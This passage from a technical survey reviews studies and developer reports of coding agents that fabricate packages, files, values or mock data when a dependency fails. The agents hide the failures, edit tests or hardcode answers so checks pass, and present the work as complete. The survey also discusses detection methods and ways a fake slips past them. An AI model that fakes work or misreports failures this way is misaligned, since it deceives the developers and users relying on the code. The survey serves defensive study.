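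With a broken file reader, the 11 models failed to report the problem in 62.5 percent of cases on average, ranging from 27.5 percent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 percent for Kimi K2. When the file lacked the answer, the average rate of failure to report was 76 percent. In 54 percent of the decoy tasks, the agent used the decoy without admitting it. The two kinds of download task are the most relevant to fakes, because a file the agent invents resembles a substitute package, with the expected name and made-up contents. When the document existed online but the agent couldn't download it, the agent wrote the file itself and passed it off as the download in 22 percent of cases. When the document did not exist, the agent did this in 45 percent of cases.

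Guo and colleagues count an agent as honest if it even hints anywhere that a file is synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote synthetic files but usually labeled them, so its rates of file fabrication were only 5 and 0 percent. In production code, a label helps only if a reviewer reads it before the fake goes live.

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a fake inside production code. The task has eight groups of three Python files. Each group depends on a random number stored in a separate file, and the code must contain the number itself because the task forbids importing it. In 46 runs, the researchers deleted all eight number files and hid the tests. The agent said it was blocked in 17 runs, created a missing number file in 3, and continued without doing either in 26. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers describe agents that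 left placeholders or wrote made-up numbers directly into the code, so more than 3 of the runs probably had invented values.

How often agents reported the missing files varied widely by model. Claude Opus reported them in all 8 of its runs, Claude Fable in 6, Claude Sonnet in 2 and Claude Haiku in 1. GPT-5, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, reported them in none of its 8 runs, and GLM-5.2, running in a tool called opencode, in none of its 6. The GLM-5.2 result may be less reliable, because the researchers dropped opencode from a related experiment after it looked for its files in the wrong directory. Haiku was the only model that created the missing files.

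The agents gained nothing by inventing a number, because the hidden tests checked for the real one. With all eight numbers available, 32 tests passed; with four missing, 16 passed; and with all eight missing, none did. Matter's agents, by contrast, could read the tests and write a package that satisfied them. Hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

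Written instructions worked much better in another experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues than for Matter. When a style guide contradicted the existing code, agents followed the guide in all 39 runs, even where it demanded worse code. One plausible explanation is that an agent can obey a style guide and still finish its task, but no agent could finish while obeying Matter's ban.

### Why the rates differ

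Two further studies found lower rates. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes 30 tasks in which files, databases and web services failed in realistic ways, and *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines agents whose tools did not return the value they needed. Side by side, the results range from a few percent to every run:

| Study | What the agent lacked | What counted | Share of runs |
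|---|---|---|---|
| Matter, no rule, SetupX | an unobtainable package | the tests pass | 16 of 16 |
| *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 | tests that agree with the task | the altered tests pass | 2.9% and 76% in two sets |
| Gomez, no measures | correct tests | a hardcoded answer or an edited test file | 23.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | a readable or downloadable file | a final answer that hides the problem | 54–76%, by type of task |
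| Mohammadi and colleagues | eight numbers | no statement that the agent is blocked | 29 of 46 |
| *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* | a working tool | a confident fabrication | 6–26% |
| *Fabrication After Tool Failure* | a value from a tool | an asserted value or an invented excuse | 10–25%, by prompt |

These percentages measure different things, so a ranking would be meaningless. For example, Guo and colleagues count GPT-5's labeled files as honest, while Matter would count a labeled stub as fabrication if the tests passed.

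Some of the gap arises because Matter's repositories offered no honest solution. Gomez's problems had defective tests, but agents could still solve them properly, and they solved about half. Gomez's figure is also too high for models in general, because the main experiment left out six models that hacked in fewer than 8 percent of runs in a first screening.

Agents also differ in whether they notice the failure. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, they typically accepted bad data when they first encountered it, without noticing anything wrong. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* attributes most of the variation to whether the failure is explicit in the tool's reply, and finds that adding one sentence about failed tools reduces dishonest answers by a factor of about ten. This is encouraging for cases where the agent is unaware of the failure, but it does not explain Matter's results, because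 those agents saw the installation fail and several wrote that the package was unavailable before they invented it.

Pressure to deliver something in a particular form seems to explain part of the rest. Many of Guo and colleagues' tasks required a fixed format, such as one choice from a list. When the format was not required, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5 to 47.5 percent for one of DeepSeek's models and from 95 to 72.5 percent for Kimi K2. An explicit instruction to avoid guessing and report problems also helped, but the rate was still 25 to 50 percent in the three models they tested. Requiring a passing test run is similar but harsher, because an agent cannot meet the requirement by honestly reporting a failure. In Matter's experiment with the wording, agents given a softer request stopped inventing packages only when they were also clearly told not to, and Qwen mostly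 needed an easy way to end the task as well.

### Import rules on agents' code

None of these studies ran an import rule on the agents' code. Matter checked only whether the tests passed, and left detecting replacements directly in the finished environment to future work. Gomez used a language model to inspect the code and also checked for edited test files. Guo and colleagues restricted imports, but only to stop agents from reading the blocked files through their own code. Mohammadi and colleagues built an import graph to estimate which files an agent needed to read.

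The packages that Matter's agents wrote and installed are the substitute packages in the earlier table of nine fakes, and only a check on package origin would have detected them. This check would have been easy to apply because the agents could not reach any approved source for the packages, so any installed copy had to be fake. It would have had to run outside the agent's container, though, because MinimalSetupAgent had full administrator rights there and could have changed the list of approved packages. Matter did not count how many of the fakes were installed packages, files in the repository or altered tests, so the share that an import ban might have detected is unknown.

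Import rules cannot catch the invented numbers in Mohammadi and colleagues' task, because writing a number into a file creates no import edge. The import graph contained only 40 percent of even the real dependencies in these tasks, which the researchers knew because they had designed them. Their estimate of what the agents had read wrongly gave a perfect score in the runs where every number file was missing, because the agents had written the files themselves and the estimate counted them. A substitute package satisfies a rule against missing packages in much the same way.

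Other researchers, including Sharma, have run import checks on agents' code, but mostly on tasks where no dependency is missing. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had six models build a small task-management program whose services were not allowed to call each other directly. A static check searched for forbidden imports, and a language model acting as judge separately scored how well each program followed the rules, out of 10. In 11 of 90 programs, the check found no violation but the judge gave a score of 5 or lower. One reason was that services received each other through their constructors, which is also how `Main` can give the checkout any gateway. The count depends on the judge, since a second model gave higher scores on average.

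Canedo also ran three trials without any instructions about architecture. The check again found no violations, but the average score for following the rules was 3 out of 10. The agents put everything into simple handlers around a shared data store, so there were probably few boundaries for an import to cross. These programs contained no fakes in the sense used here, because the specification called for in-memory storage and involved no outside service.

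*Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation* (2025) reports a smaller comparison in which a rule barred core business code from importing database or network code. GPT-5.1 broke the rule in none of 5 runs, Claude 4.5 in 1 and Llama 3 in 4. This kind of rule can reject a real client and accept a fake. One of the forbidden imports was `urllib3`, a Python library for sending web requests, which a real payment client might need.

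*Constraint Decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) comes closer to everyday feature work. It includes 20 tasks that add a feature, with a prescribed architecture and database. However, it studies how agents cope with structural requirements, not what they do when they cannot reach a service.

An experiment on the shop would have to combine the two lines of research. Researchers would give an agent the checkout code, an `ApprovingGateway` in the test package and no network access, then ask it to add card payments and get the tests to pass. Half of the runs would include an import ban, and the researchers would record where each fake ended up. If the ban only moves the fakes, the number of imported doubles will fall and the number of classes like `LocalGateway` will rise by about the same amount.

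## Experiments on dependency checkers and on agents that must satisfy them

An import ban can fail even when the fake is in a location the ban covers, because the checker may miss the import. A working check also achieves nothing if agents ignore it. Researchers have measured how many dependencies checkers find and how agents respond to failed checks. They tested ordinary dependencies and coding rules, so the results apply to fakes only indirectly.

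### How many edges checkers find

In *The accuracy of dependency analysis in static architecture compliance checking* (2017), Pruijt, Köppe and colleagues tested ten checkers on Java code written to contain 34 types of dependency. On average, the tools reported 77 percent of the dependencies in this code and 72 percent of those in a module of FreeMind, an open-source mind-mapping program. The results varied widely between tools. The researchers identified ten types of dependency that are hard to detect, and counted how often these occur in five open-source systems to show that missing them matters in practice.

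*Accuracy Test of Software Architecture Compliance Checking Tools*, the test manual by Pruijt, Köppe and colleagues (2015), lists 25 direct and nine indirect types of dependency. In a direct dependency, a class calls another class's methods, reads its variables, extends it, names it as a type, uses it as an annotation or imports it. The indirect types connect one class to another through a third. All the rules in the test are bans. The test has 64 classes with a dependency that breaks a ban and 64 copies with the same dependencies in packages where they are allowed, so any violation a tool reports in the copies is a false alarm.

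To isolate each type, the test code declares many variables in a shared parent class. In the shop, the same arrangement would look like this:

```java
// BaseCheckout.java
import shop.testing.ApprovingGateway;

class BaseCheckout {
    protected ApprovingGateway gateway = new ApprovingGateway();
}

// Checkout.java
class Checkout extends BaseCheckout {
    Receipt pay(Card card, Money amount) {
        return gateway.charge(card, amount);
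    }
}
```

`Checkout` calls the fake without naming it. A tool that reads only imports finds the edge from `BaseCheckout` to the fake but misses the one from `Checkout`, so it would lose a point in the benchmark. In the shop, a check that bans the fake from all production code would still fail because of `BaseCheckout`. To get credit in the benchmark, a tool must also report the right type of dependency. If a case is about constructor calls, and a test class both imports another class and calls its constructor, a tool that reports only the import gets no credit.

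A ban would therefore probably detect an imported fake more than 77 percent of the time. The tool needs to find only one edge, and a `Main` that uses `ApprovingGateway` usually supplies at least two, the import and the constructor call. A required-dependency rule, by contrast, fails if the tool overlooks every edge from `Main` to `ProviderClient`, even when the shop uses the real client.

These figures describe tools from 2017, and newer ones may do better. However, Ghimire and Damian cite the benchmark and say their own import checker has the same problem. The benchmark contains no fakes.

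### Links that exist only at run time

None of the 25 direct types involves reflection or loading a class by name. *Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) gives some idea of what a checker misses in those cases. The study's three Python programs, of 27 to 30 modules each, were generated, so every link between modules was known in advance. Import statements accounted for about 67 percent of the links, calls between modules at run time for 17 percent, and flows of data for 7 percent. The other 9 percent came from a registry that reads module names from a configuration file and loads those modules.

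The registry works like the version of the shop that loads its gateway by name. A simple search method that followed imports found none of the 19 registry links. Another simple method, which started with the configuration files, found all 19, as did the two strongest language models in the study. Each method had a limited number of steps and opened only about half of the files, so it also missed many ordinary imports. A checker that read every file would find all the imports, but not the third of the links that aren't imports.

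That third results from the template used to generate the programs, so it is not an estimate for real software. The result for configuration files is more useful. A team could check that the shop's live settings name `shop.provider.ProviderClient` as the gateway. The check would also have to fail if the setting were missing, because the fake is the default. Sapunov's programs contained planted rules, including forbidden dependencies, but no fakes.

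### Language models as judges of design decisions

Language models can also judge rules that no import graph can express. Many teams record each important design choice and its reasons in a short document called an architectural decision record. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had four models judge whether 109 open-source projects followed their own records. The 980 records contained 1,317 accepted decisions. For each decision, a search selected the five most similar pieces of code. One model then answered that the code complied, that it did not, or that code alone could not settle the question, and the other three models reviewed the answer.

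Researchers checked 305 decisions by hand. The models were right in 83 to 91 percent of these cases and found 77 to 92 percent of the violations. They did best when the code clearly followed a decision. Three of the four models identified only 64 to 69 percent of the cases that code could not settle, and the fourth identified more only because it labeled too many cases that way.

Of 92 cases that models misjudged, 39 concerned infrastructure and deployment, such as settings for Docker or Kubernetes. This is a share of the errors, not an error rate, so it partly depends on how common such decisions were in the sample. These errors still matter for fakes because deployment settings can determine which gateway the live shop uses.

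Su and colleagues counted a decision as violated if the code contradicted it or if the selected code showed no trace of it. In principle, the second condition covers a fake that has replaced the real client. But suppose the shop has recorded a decision that all card payments go through the provider. The search might select `ProviderClient`, which still exists, and omit the line in `Main` that now creates `LocalGateway`. Given what looks like a working payment client, the model would probably classify the code as compliant.

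The study looked at violations of the projects' own decisions, whatever those were, and has no separate category for fakes. It also tested only small models, with at most 14.8 billion parameters, so the strongest current models would probably do better.

### Turning written instructions into checks

Sharma's system, ContextCov, checks an agent's work as it proceeds, whereas the studies so far judged finished code. It splits the instruction file that many projects keep for agents into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one, since they can limit where a rule applies. "Use pytest" under the heading "Backend", for example, should not apply to the rest of the project. A language model then rewrites each rule as a complete statement. Besides the structural checks and model warnings described earlier, ContextCov produces two other kinds of check. For rules about commands, it puts a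 small program in front of tools such as `npm` that blocks forbidden uses. For rules about coding style, it creates searches through the parsed source code.

Sharma tested the system on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects. The tasks were older than the custom of writing instruction files, so a language model wrote the files from each project's existing documentation and settings. ContextCov turned them into 788 checks. The same agent then attempted every task in three setups, and in the last two it could correct its work up to five times:

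| Feedback to the agent | Final changes without violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the instruction file | 201 of 300 (67.0%) | 159 |
| Comments from another language model | 151 of 300 (50.3%) | 157 |
| ContextCov's checks | 265 of 300 (88.3%) | 172 |

Part of the improvement came from the experiment's design, because the same checks counted violations at the end and gave feedback during the work, and only the agents in the last row received that feedback. The checks also made mistakes. People reviewed a sample of 384 violations that ContextCov had reported in the projects' existing code and found that about 83 percent were real.

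The result for comments from another model is harder to interpret. Sharma also reports that model's own assessment of the same 300 changes. Its number of changes without violations (151) and average number of violations (1.01) exactly match the results of the executable checks. Two such different methods are unlikely to match by chance, so one set of figures may have been copied from the other. The comparison between 67.0 and 88.3 percent does not depend on this result.

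Agents with ContextCov's checks solved slightly more bug-fixing tasks than agents without them, and chance alone would produce a difference this large only about three times in 100. All the remaining violations were about coding style, which suggests that agents correct a forbidden import when a check points it out. But 109 of the 265 changes without violations failed the project's tests, so following the rules did not reliably mean the code worked.

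Sharma's categories of rules do not include fakes, and none of the tasks involved a withheld service. If the shop's instruction file said "Production code must not use test doubles", ContextCov might turn this into an import check or a search for suspicious names, either of which would accept `LocalGateway`. The command checks might help against substitute packages by refusing to install from a local folder. An agent could get around this by calling the installer by its full path, and Sharma does not claim that the system protects against deliberate evasion.

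### Checks for links that must exist

Most of the rules so far are prohibitions. *CodeSpec* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also checks for links that must exist. Before writing a feature, the agent divides the request into smaller requirements. For each one, it plans a chain of functions or classes from the feature's entry point to its visible result. It must justify every link with evidence from both the request and the existing code.

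CodeSpec then turns each chain into two sets of checks. The architecture checks ask whether each planned part exists, whether neighboring parts have the intended connection, and whether data passes between them as planned. For card payments in the shop, they might be:

```
part        ProviderClient exists
connection  Main creates ProviderClient
connection  ProviderClient.charge calls the HTTP client
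data flow   the amount reaches the request to the provider
data flow   the provider's answer reaches the receipt
```

These checks look for absences, in the terms of the reflexion model, which Wang and colleagues name as one of their inspirations. They are stricter than the required-dependency rules described earlier. A `LocalGateway` with an unused HTTP client satisfies the rule that every gateway must use the network library, but it would fail both data-flow checks if they covered every gateway.

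The second set of checks runs the code and examines its results, its handling of unusual input and its state changes. After each round of editing, the agent receives a list of failed checks and continues until all of them pass or it runs out of steps. In one task, the agent had to add a tracing feature to MLflow, a tool for managing machine learning projects. Two methods that kept the plan as ordinary text produced most of the pieces but failed to connect some of them. For example, a necessary import between two modules was missing. The result passed 56.7 percent of the tests.

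Other papers quote CodeSpec's result as 71.8 percent of tests passed, against 43.8 percent when the same plan remains text. Those figures cover only tasks with instructions of 3,000 to 5,000 words, within a set of 30 tasks. On tasks with shorter instructions, the two versions performed about equally well. An experiment on the full set of 30 tasks shows what each kind of check contributed:

| Checks | Tests passed | Tasks completed |
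|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 7 |
| Architecture only | 64.0% | 6 |
| Behavior only | 66.6% | 7 |
| Both | 70.7% | 9 |

Each percentage is uncertain by five or six points, so the order of the middle rows means little. Architecture checks alone made almost no difference. In a larger set of 100 tasks, CodeSpec passed more tests than any other system, but it completed 17 whole tasks while a much simpler agent completed 24.

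Wang and colleagues did not test for fakes. Their behavior checks nevertheless suggest a way to detect the fallback inside `ProviderClient`, which none of the seven checks compared earlier can find. If the real client is supposed to refuse charges when it has no key, the team can test exactly that:

```java
@Test
void refusesToChargeWithoutKey() {
    PaymentGateway gateway = new ProviderClient(null);
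    assertThrows(IllegalStateException.class,
        () -> gateway.charge(card, amount));
}
```

The test needs no network, so an agent in a sealed environment can run it. It fails if `ProviderClient` approves charges without a key or always returns fixed data. Somebody other than the agent should write the test, because an agent that considers a fake acceptable could write checks that the fake passes. CodeSpec has this risk, since the same model writes the checks and the code.

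### Agents and a required database

A real service also makes a task harder, which gives an agent a reason to avoid the service. To measure how much harder, Dente and colleagues asked agents to write the server for a small publishing site with articles, comments and followers. In the easiest version, the agents could organize the code and store the data as they liked. The hardest version prescribed four layers of code, a particular database and a particular library for accessing it. Tests sent web requests to the finished server and made 291 checks on its replies.

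Dente and colleagues found that the share of passed checks fell by an average of 30 points between the easiest and hardest versions, counting only their eight capable combinations of agent and model. Their October 2026 conference abstract still gives 30, but later papers give either 30 or 27. The lower figure probably comes from averaging all eleven combinations in their results, which gives about 27. Of the three weaker combinations, two scored close to zero on the hardest version, and the third scored below 7 percent even on the easiest, so its score could fall by less than 7 points.

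The database caused most of the loss. Requiring PostgreSQL, a database that runs as a separate server, caused a loss of 19.3 points, and requiring SQLite, which keeps its data in a file, caused a loss of 14.3. The layers accounted for 9.1 points, and the access library for at most 1.5.

An agent could have avoided the database by keeping all the data in memory. The tests would not have detected this, because they checked only the server's replies. A static check meant to prevent it searched the new code for signs of the required database, such as its address or an import of its library, and for signs of the other database. If a server failed the check, its score dropped to zero.

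At most 0.7 percent of the runs that passed the tests broke any of the structural rules. Dente and colleagues do not report any case in which an agent replaced the database with in-memory storage, but their check could have missed some. It would reject a server that never mentions PostgreSQL, but accept one that imports the PostgreSQL library and then stores everything in a dictionary. They acknowledge that code can match their search patterns and still break the rule when it runs. They did not apply these checks to the 20 tasks that added features to existing programs.

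The agents had a working PostgreSQL server, and the instructions included its address and password. Few of them seem to have avoided it, although using it made the task much harder. Matter's agents could not obtain the package they needed, and they almost always invented one unless clear instructions stopped them. The models and tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that access to the real service matters more than how difficult it is to use.

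### Faults that only one method finds

Static checks and language models also differ on which programs break the rules. In Canedo's experiment, some programs passed the import check but got low scores from a model judge. The correlation between the check's results and the judge's scores was only 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The static check covered about 80 percent of the prescribed architecture. Each method found problems that the other missed, but the low correlation may partly reflect how rarely the static check found anything. For instance, the static check found no violations in any of the programs that the strongest Claude model built from plain text.

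A separate automatic check counted how many of the 25 web routes required by the specification the models implemented. The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, implemented 33 percent of them from a plain-text specification and all of them when the specification included exact TypeScript interfaces. This kind of check can detect a missing payment route but would presumably count one that approves every card, and Canedo did not test for fakes.

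One requirement in Canedo's task shows what agents do when a rule blocks the obvious solution. The program had to notify the person responsible for a task when somebody commented on it. The comment service did not have that person's name, and the rules forbade it to query the task service directly. The best programs had the router supply the name when it created the comment. Some of the agents that worked from plain text intercepted messages between services or sent them a second time through the router, and others broke the rule without mentioning it.

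## What commits and incident reports show

Coding agents often leave their names in the history of public repositories, so researchers can count how many of the agents' commits break a dependency rule or add a mock to a test. These counts include only what the researchers' software recognizes, and none of the studies below searched production code for fakes. Developers report finding fakes there, but their reports don't show how common this is.

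### Rules that the code already broke

Ghimire and Damian drew their 184 dependency rules from 3,602 instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md`, in 3,346 open-source projects. A keyword search and a language model found 357 sentences that stated a dependency rule, but a program could check only about half of them. Some of the others named parts of the software that didn't match any folder. The 184 rules came from 115 of the projects, so most projects had no checkable rule about imports.

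The import checker reported that the code already broke 51 of these rules on the day they were written. Human reviewers confirmed 33 of those cases, or 18 percent of all the rules. They rejected the others for reasons such as an exception that the checker didn't know about. In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, every offending import was older than the project's first instruction file. One file prohibited agents from importing `encoding/json`, a standard Go library, in business code that already imported it in 107 places. Of the 51 flagged rules, 50 still had violations at the end of the study, although the researchers followed a typical file for only about two months.

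A ban on test doubles could start in the same way. If `Main` already uses `ApprovingGateway` when somebody adds the ban to `CLAUDE.md`, an agent finds both the rule and a working example that breaks it. Ghimire and Damian leave the question of which one an agent follows to future experiments. They cite earlier work in which a check ran automatically during development and the team fixed the violations before each release, so a team that cares about the ban should turn it into a test.

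None of the example rules in the paper concerns test code. They cover subjects such as a user interface library that a team is removing, an old package, and imports between modules. The results distinguish internal modules from outside libraries but have no category for test packages or mocks. The example closest to a ban on fakes is a rule that agents must never fall back on a library called `serde_json` and must use one called Norito instead. The code broke this rule in 24 places, but `serde_json` is a working library rather than a fake.

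### Why a low rate says nothing about fakes

Ghimire and Damian also looked at what happened after the rules existed. They found 7,480 commits that changed files covered by a rule, and reviewers confirmed that 14 of these added a forbidden import:

| Commits | Number | Confirmed new violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a visible trace of an agent | 1,728 | 5 | 0.29% |
| Others | 5,752 | 9 | 0.16% |

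The difference could easily be chance. Within the same projects, the odds of a violation were 2.6 times as high for agents, but the uncertainty interval runs from 0.7 to 10.2 times. The researchers estimate that they would need about 54,000 commits for a firm answer. The second group also includes some agents' work, because not every agent signs its commits.

A commit that adds `LocalGateway` counts as clean, so the rate would still be 0.29 percent if each of the other 1,723 agent-assisted commits had added such a class. The rate therefore doesn't show that agents rarely put fakes into production code.

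A fake can even look like an improvement. The study counts a repair when a commit removes a forbidden import without adding it somewhere else. Suppose only `shop.provider` may use Java's HTTP client, and `Checkout` breaks this rule by contacting the payment provider directly. An agent that cannot reach the provider might replace the call with a fixed approval and delete the import, which it no longer needs. The checker would record a repaired rule, and the shop would stop collecting money. (The study found 29 commits that removed forbidden imports, only two of them with an agent's help, and nothing suggests that any of them added a fake.)

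None of the five confirmed violations by agents involved test doubles either. The agents imported a graphics toolkit into a layer that should not use one, used a library directly instead of through the project's wrapper, or bypassed required import names.

### Mocks in agents' tests

A much larger study does count test doubles, but only in test files. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Whenever a commit changed a test file, their program searched the added lines for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". It found them in 36 percent of agents' test commits (3,934 of 11,035) and in 26 percent of other test commits (40,966 of 158,326).

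These figures are shares of the commits that change tests, although the paper's abstract presents them as shares of all commits. The shares of all commits are about 8 percent for agents and 3 percent for others. The relative gap is wider here because agents also change tests more often, in 23 percent of their commits compared with 13 percent for others.

Some of the difference comes from the projects that use agents most. Hora and Robbes compared agents with other committers in the same repositories. Where agents had made at least 50 commits, the typical share was 36 percent for agents and 28 percent for other committers, compared with 27 and 24 percent where agents had made fewer. They also report that agents mostly use mocks and rarely other kinds of double. Since their program sorted doubles by the words in their names, this may mean only that agents prefer the word "mock".

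The program did not search production files, so the study cannot show whether agents also put more fakes there. Running the same search on production files would help only a little, because the search has the same weakness as a naming rule.

More mocks in tests can make a fake in production harder to notice. If a test replaces the payment gateway with a mock, it passes whether the shop's real gateway works, fails or approves everything. A passing test also doesn't show that the mock behaves like the real component. For *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), Ning, Dong and colleagues removed the mocks from the tests in 165 tasks based on real Java and Python projects and asked language models and coding agents to write new ones. The agents' Java tests compiled and passed much more often than those of models working without tools. But the agents' mocks were not consistently closer to the originals,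 and they were no better at exposing faults in how the code used its dependencies. Models and agents both had the most trouble with the values a stub should return and the arguments a test should expect. With more time, agents wrote a few more tests that ran, but their mocks were no more accurate.

For the shop, this means an agent could write a `ProviderClient` and a mock of the provider that contain the same mistake. The test would pass, but the first real charge would fail.

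### Test libraries on the wrong list

Mocking libraries can also reach production through a project's list of packages. *A Longitudinal Study of Dependency Reclassifications in JavaScript Projects* (Liu, Bogdan and Baudry, 2026) traced how 33,087 projects changed their `package.json` files, which separate production packages from development packages. Test frameworks such as Jest and Mocha accounted for 1,933 moves from the production list to the development list, or 5.8 percent of all such moves. Packages of all kinds typically spent 178 days on the production list before someone moved them.

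These figures include only corrected mistakes, so they leave out test libraries still on the wrong list. They also don't show that production code used the libraries, because npm installs whatever is on the list without checking whether the program needs it at run time.

Some teams also have a reason to put development tools on the production list. Liu and colleagues describe a health-tracking app whose developers moved 41 packages, mostly build tools, to the development list and moved them back about six hours later. Their hosting service built the app on the server but installed only production packages, so the build tools were missing.

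A wrong entry weakens dependency-cruiser's `not-to-dev-dep` rule, which relies on the development list. If Jest is on the production list, the rule allows production code to import it and create mocks. A rule that bans Jest by name does not depend on the list.

The opposite mistake is also common, and packages on the development list often end up in the released program. *Not All Dependencies are Equal* (2022) examined a set of npm projects and found that 28.2 percent of the packages that reached production were on the development list. The researchers think this is unlikely without a bundler. The figure covers every kind of package, not just mocks.

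### Unfinished code that somebody noticed

No one seems to have published a count of placeholder code in agents' pull requests. The closest figures come from *TODO* (2026), a study of code comments in which developers mention an AI tool and admit a problem with the code. Of 81 such comments, 33 concerned poor design or temporary workarounds, 17 missing or unfinished features, and 17 missing tests. In one case, the developer had left a function generated by Gemini unfinished.

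The study started from comments that admit a problem, which a team can find by searching. It would miss a fake like `LocalGateway`, which has no comment and looks finished. The study is therefore most informative about the fakes that do the least harm, because a developer already knows about them. It also cannot show how common fakes are in AI-written code.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) is a broader study. It tracks problems that AI coding assistants introduced into real repositories and sorts them into code smells, correctness issues and security issues. In one example, GitHub Copilot committed code that passed a command to the system shell in a risky way. A fake gateway fits none of these categories well. Its code is short and valid and contains no dangerous call, so a tool that looks for known faults would probably accept it.

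### A test tool on a live server

Test code caused damage on live servers long before coding agents existed. In 2015, PHPUnit, a widely used tool for testing PHP programs, gained a file called `eval-stdin.php` that runs any PHP code it receives. This is harmless when a developer runs the tests on her own computer, but on a web server the file could receive code from a web request, so anyone who could reach it could take control of the server. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2017-9841*, lists the affected versions as those before 4.8.28 and 5.x versions before 5.6.3.

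In *PHPUnit a security risk*, Bergmann, PHPUnit's author, describes an angry email he received from a jeweler's employee a week before Christmas 2017. The jeweler's online shop ran on WordPress with two sales add-ons, and at least one of these components included an old copy of PHPUnit. The hosting company's security scan found a PHPUnit file, and the company took the shop offline in the middle of the Christmas sales. The employee saw Bergmann's name in the file and blamed him for putting it there.

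The problem returned in January 2020, when PrestaShop, which makes another program for running online shops, disclosed that it too had shipped PHPUnit. An earlier change to `eval-stdin.php` had fixed the vulnerability on many servers, but not on those that ran PHP in a particular way. Bergmann then discovered that PHPUnit had not used the file since July 2018, and deleted it.

Attackers still look for it. CIRCL's *CVE-2017-9841 (GCVE-0-2017-9841)* (2017), a regularly updated record, shows that the US government added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in February 2022. On 23 November 2026, decoy servers that researchers use to observe attacks recorded 8,915 connections related to the flaw. These were attempts against decoys, so they don't show how many real shops still contain the file.

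This case matches none of the nine fakes compared earlier, because the shops' payment code and PHPUnit were both real. Attackers could call the file directly without any production code importing PHPUnit, so an import ban would have found nothing. A check on package origin would have accepted PHPUnit as genuine.

The protection has to come from the packaging step. Bergmann gives two rules: keep the folder of installed packages out of reach of web visitors, and keep development tools off production servers. Declaring PHPUnit as a development package is not enough. He does exactly that in his demonstration of the attack, which still works because the server publishes the whole project folder. A PHP team can build its release without development packages and then check the result:

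```bash
composer install --no-dev
test ! -d vendor/phpunit
```

Composer is PHP's usual package manager. The second command fails if the release still contains PHPUnit. A similar check could look for the shop's own test package in a release. The hosting company could find `eval-stdin.php` because every copy has the same name and a public warning describes it, but an agent's fake has no standard name and no public warning.

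### Developers' reports of agents' fakes

Users of Replit, an online service for building software with an agent, discuss such fakes in a forum thread called *Feedback on Claude’s tendency to produce fallback/mock implementations*. The first post complains that Claude writes mock code or a fallback whenever it is unsure how to do something. Another user caught Replit's assistant trying to add code that would "generate UUID if no match exists" instead of failing. A UUID is a long random identifier. In the shop, the same habit might produce this line:

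```java
String customerId = customers.findId(email)
    .orElseGet(() -> UUID.randomUUID().toString());
```

If the shop has no record of the email address, the line of code creates a made-up customer identifier. The order is then assigned to a customer who does not exist, and no error appears because the identifier has the right format.

A third user has to tell the agent explicitly to avoid mock data and to store data in the database, "not just in memory", yet keeps finding places where the agent has ignored this. A shop that kept its orders in memory would work until the next restart and then lose them.

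AI Productivity's *The Claude Code Problem No One Warns You About* retells the experience of a developer who had used Anthropic's coding agent every day for months. When the agent could not get a connection or library to work, it used mock data or placeholder code instead and presented the task as complete. In the article's example, a program fetches data from an outside service and displays it. If the request failed during development, perhaps because of a wrong password, the agent may have switched to fixed sample data. The article describes such a fault staying hidden for three days. The account is secondhand and does not include the code, so it is unclear exactly what the agent wrote.

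These descriptions are detailed enough to match most of them to a version of the fake gateway:

| Reported behavior | Closest version | What would probably detect it |
|---|---|---|
| An invented identifier when a search finds nothing | fallback inside the real code | a test that expects an error |
| Data kept in memory instead of the database | new class in a production module | a rule that every storage class must use the database library |
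| Sample data in place of the connection | fixed data under the real client's name | a rule that the client must use the network library |
| Sample data only when the connection fails | fallback inside the real client | a test that makes the connection fail and expects an error |

None of the reports mentions an import from a test package, and banning such imports would not have stopped any of the behavior in the table. Build settings and import rules may already catch most imported doubles, or the agents may have had no test package to import from, but the posts are too short to tell whether either explanation is right.

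For data kept in memory, the rule has to cover each storage class separately. The third user found the problem only in parts of the program, so the other parts presumably did use the database, and a rule that only requires the program to import the database library somewhere would pass. If the shop has an interface called `OrderStore` for saving orders, the stricter rule would be:

```java
classes().that().implement(OrderStore.class)
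    .should().dependOnClassesThat()
    .resideInAPackage("java.sql..");
```

An agent could still get around this rule by keeping the orders in a map inside `Checkout` and never calling an `OrderStore`. A test that saves an order, restarts the program and then looks for the order would detect that too.

AI Productivity recommends checking for something only real data can contain, such as a current timestamp from the live service or a value the developer does not control. This check works for either kind of sample data, as long as it can reach the service. To catch a fallback, the check must also run where the fallback is active, which may be only on the live server.

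The forum users disagree about whether instructions help. The first proposes telling the agent to stop when an implementation fails, explain the failure and wait for a decision. Another says saved instructions have had no effect, and the user with the in-memory data says specific ones help somewhat. Matter's experiments suggest they could all be right, because the same ban worked in some agent setups and failed in others. The thread is undated, and newer models may behave differently.

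Reports like these show how a fake gets into a program and why nobody notices it at first, but they can't show how often this happens. People often post about an agent that annoyed them but rarely about one that correctly reported a missing password. They also can't report the fakes they haven't found, which do the most damage. And one thread and one retold story are too few to tell whether the problem affects one session in ten or one in ten thousand.

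### Searching commits for missing links

A repository study could measure this more directly by looking for missing network or database access. Ghimire and Damian already compare the imports in each commit with those before it. A similar program could flag commits that remove network or database access from an existing client, or that add a class without such access when the other classes behind the same interface have it. Reviewers would have to read every flagged commit because the program would also flag legitimate caches. It would also miss fallbacks that leave the real connection in place.

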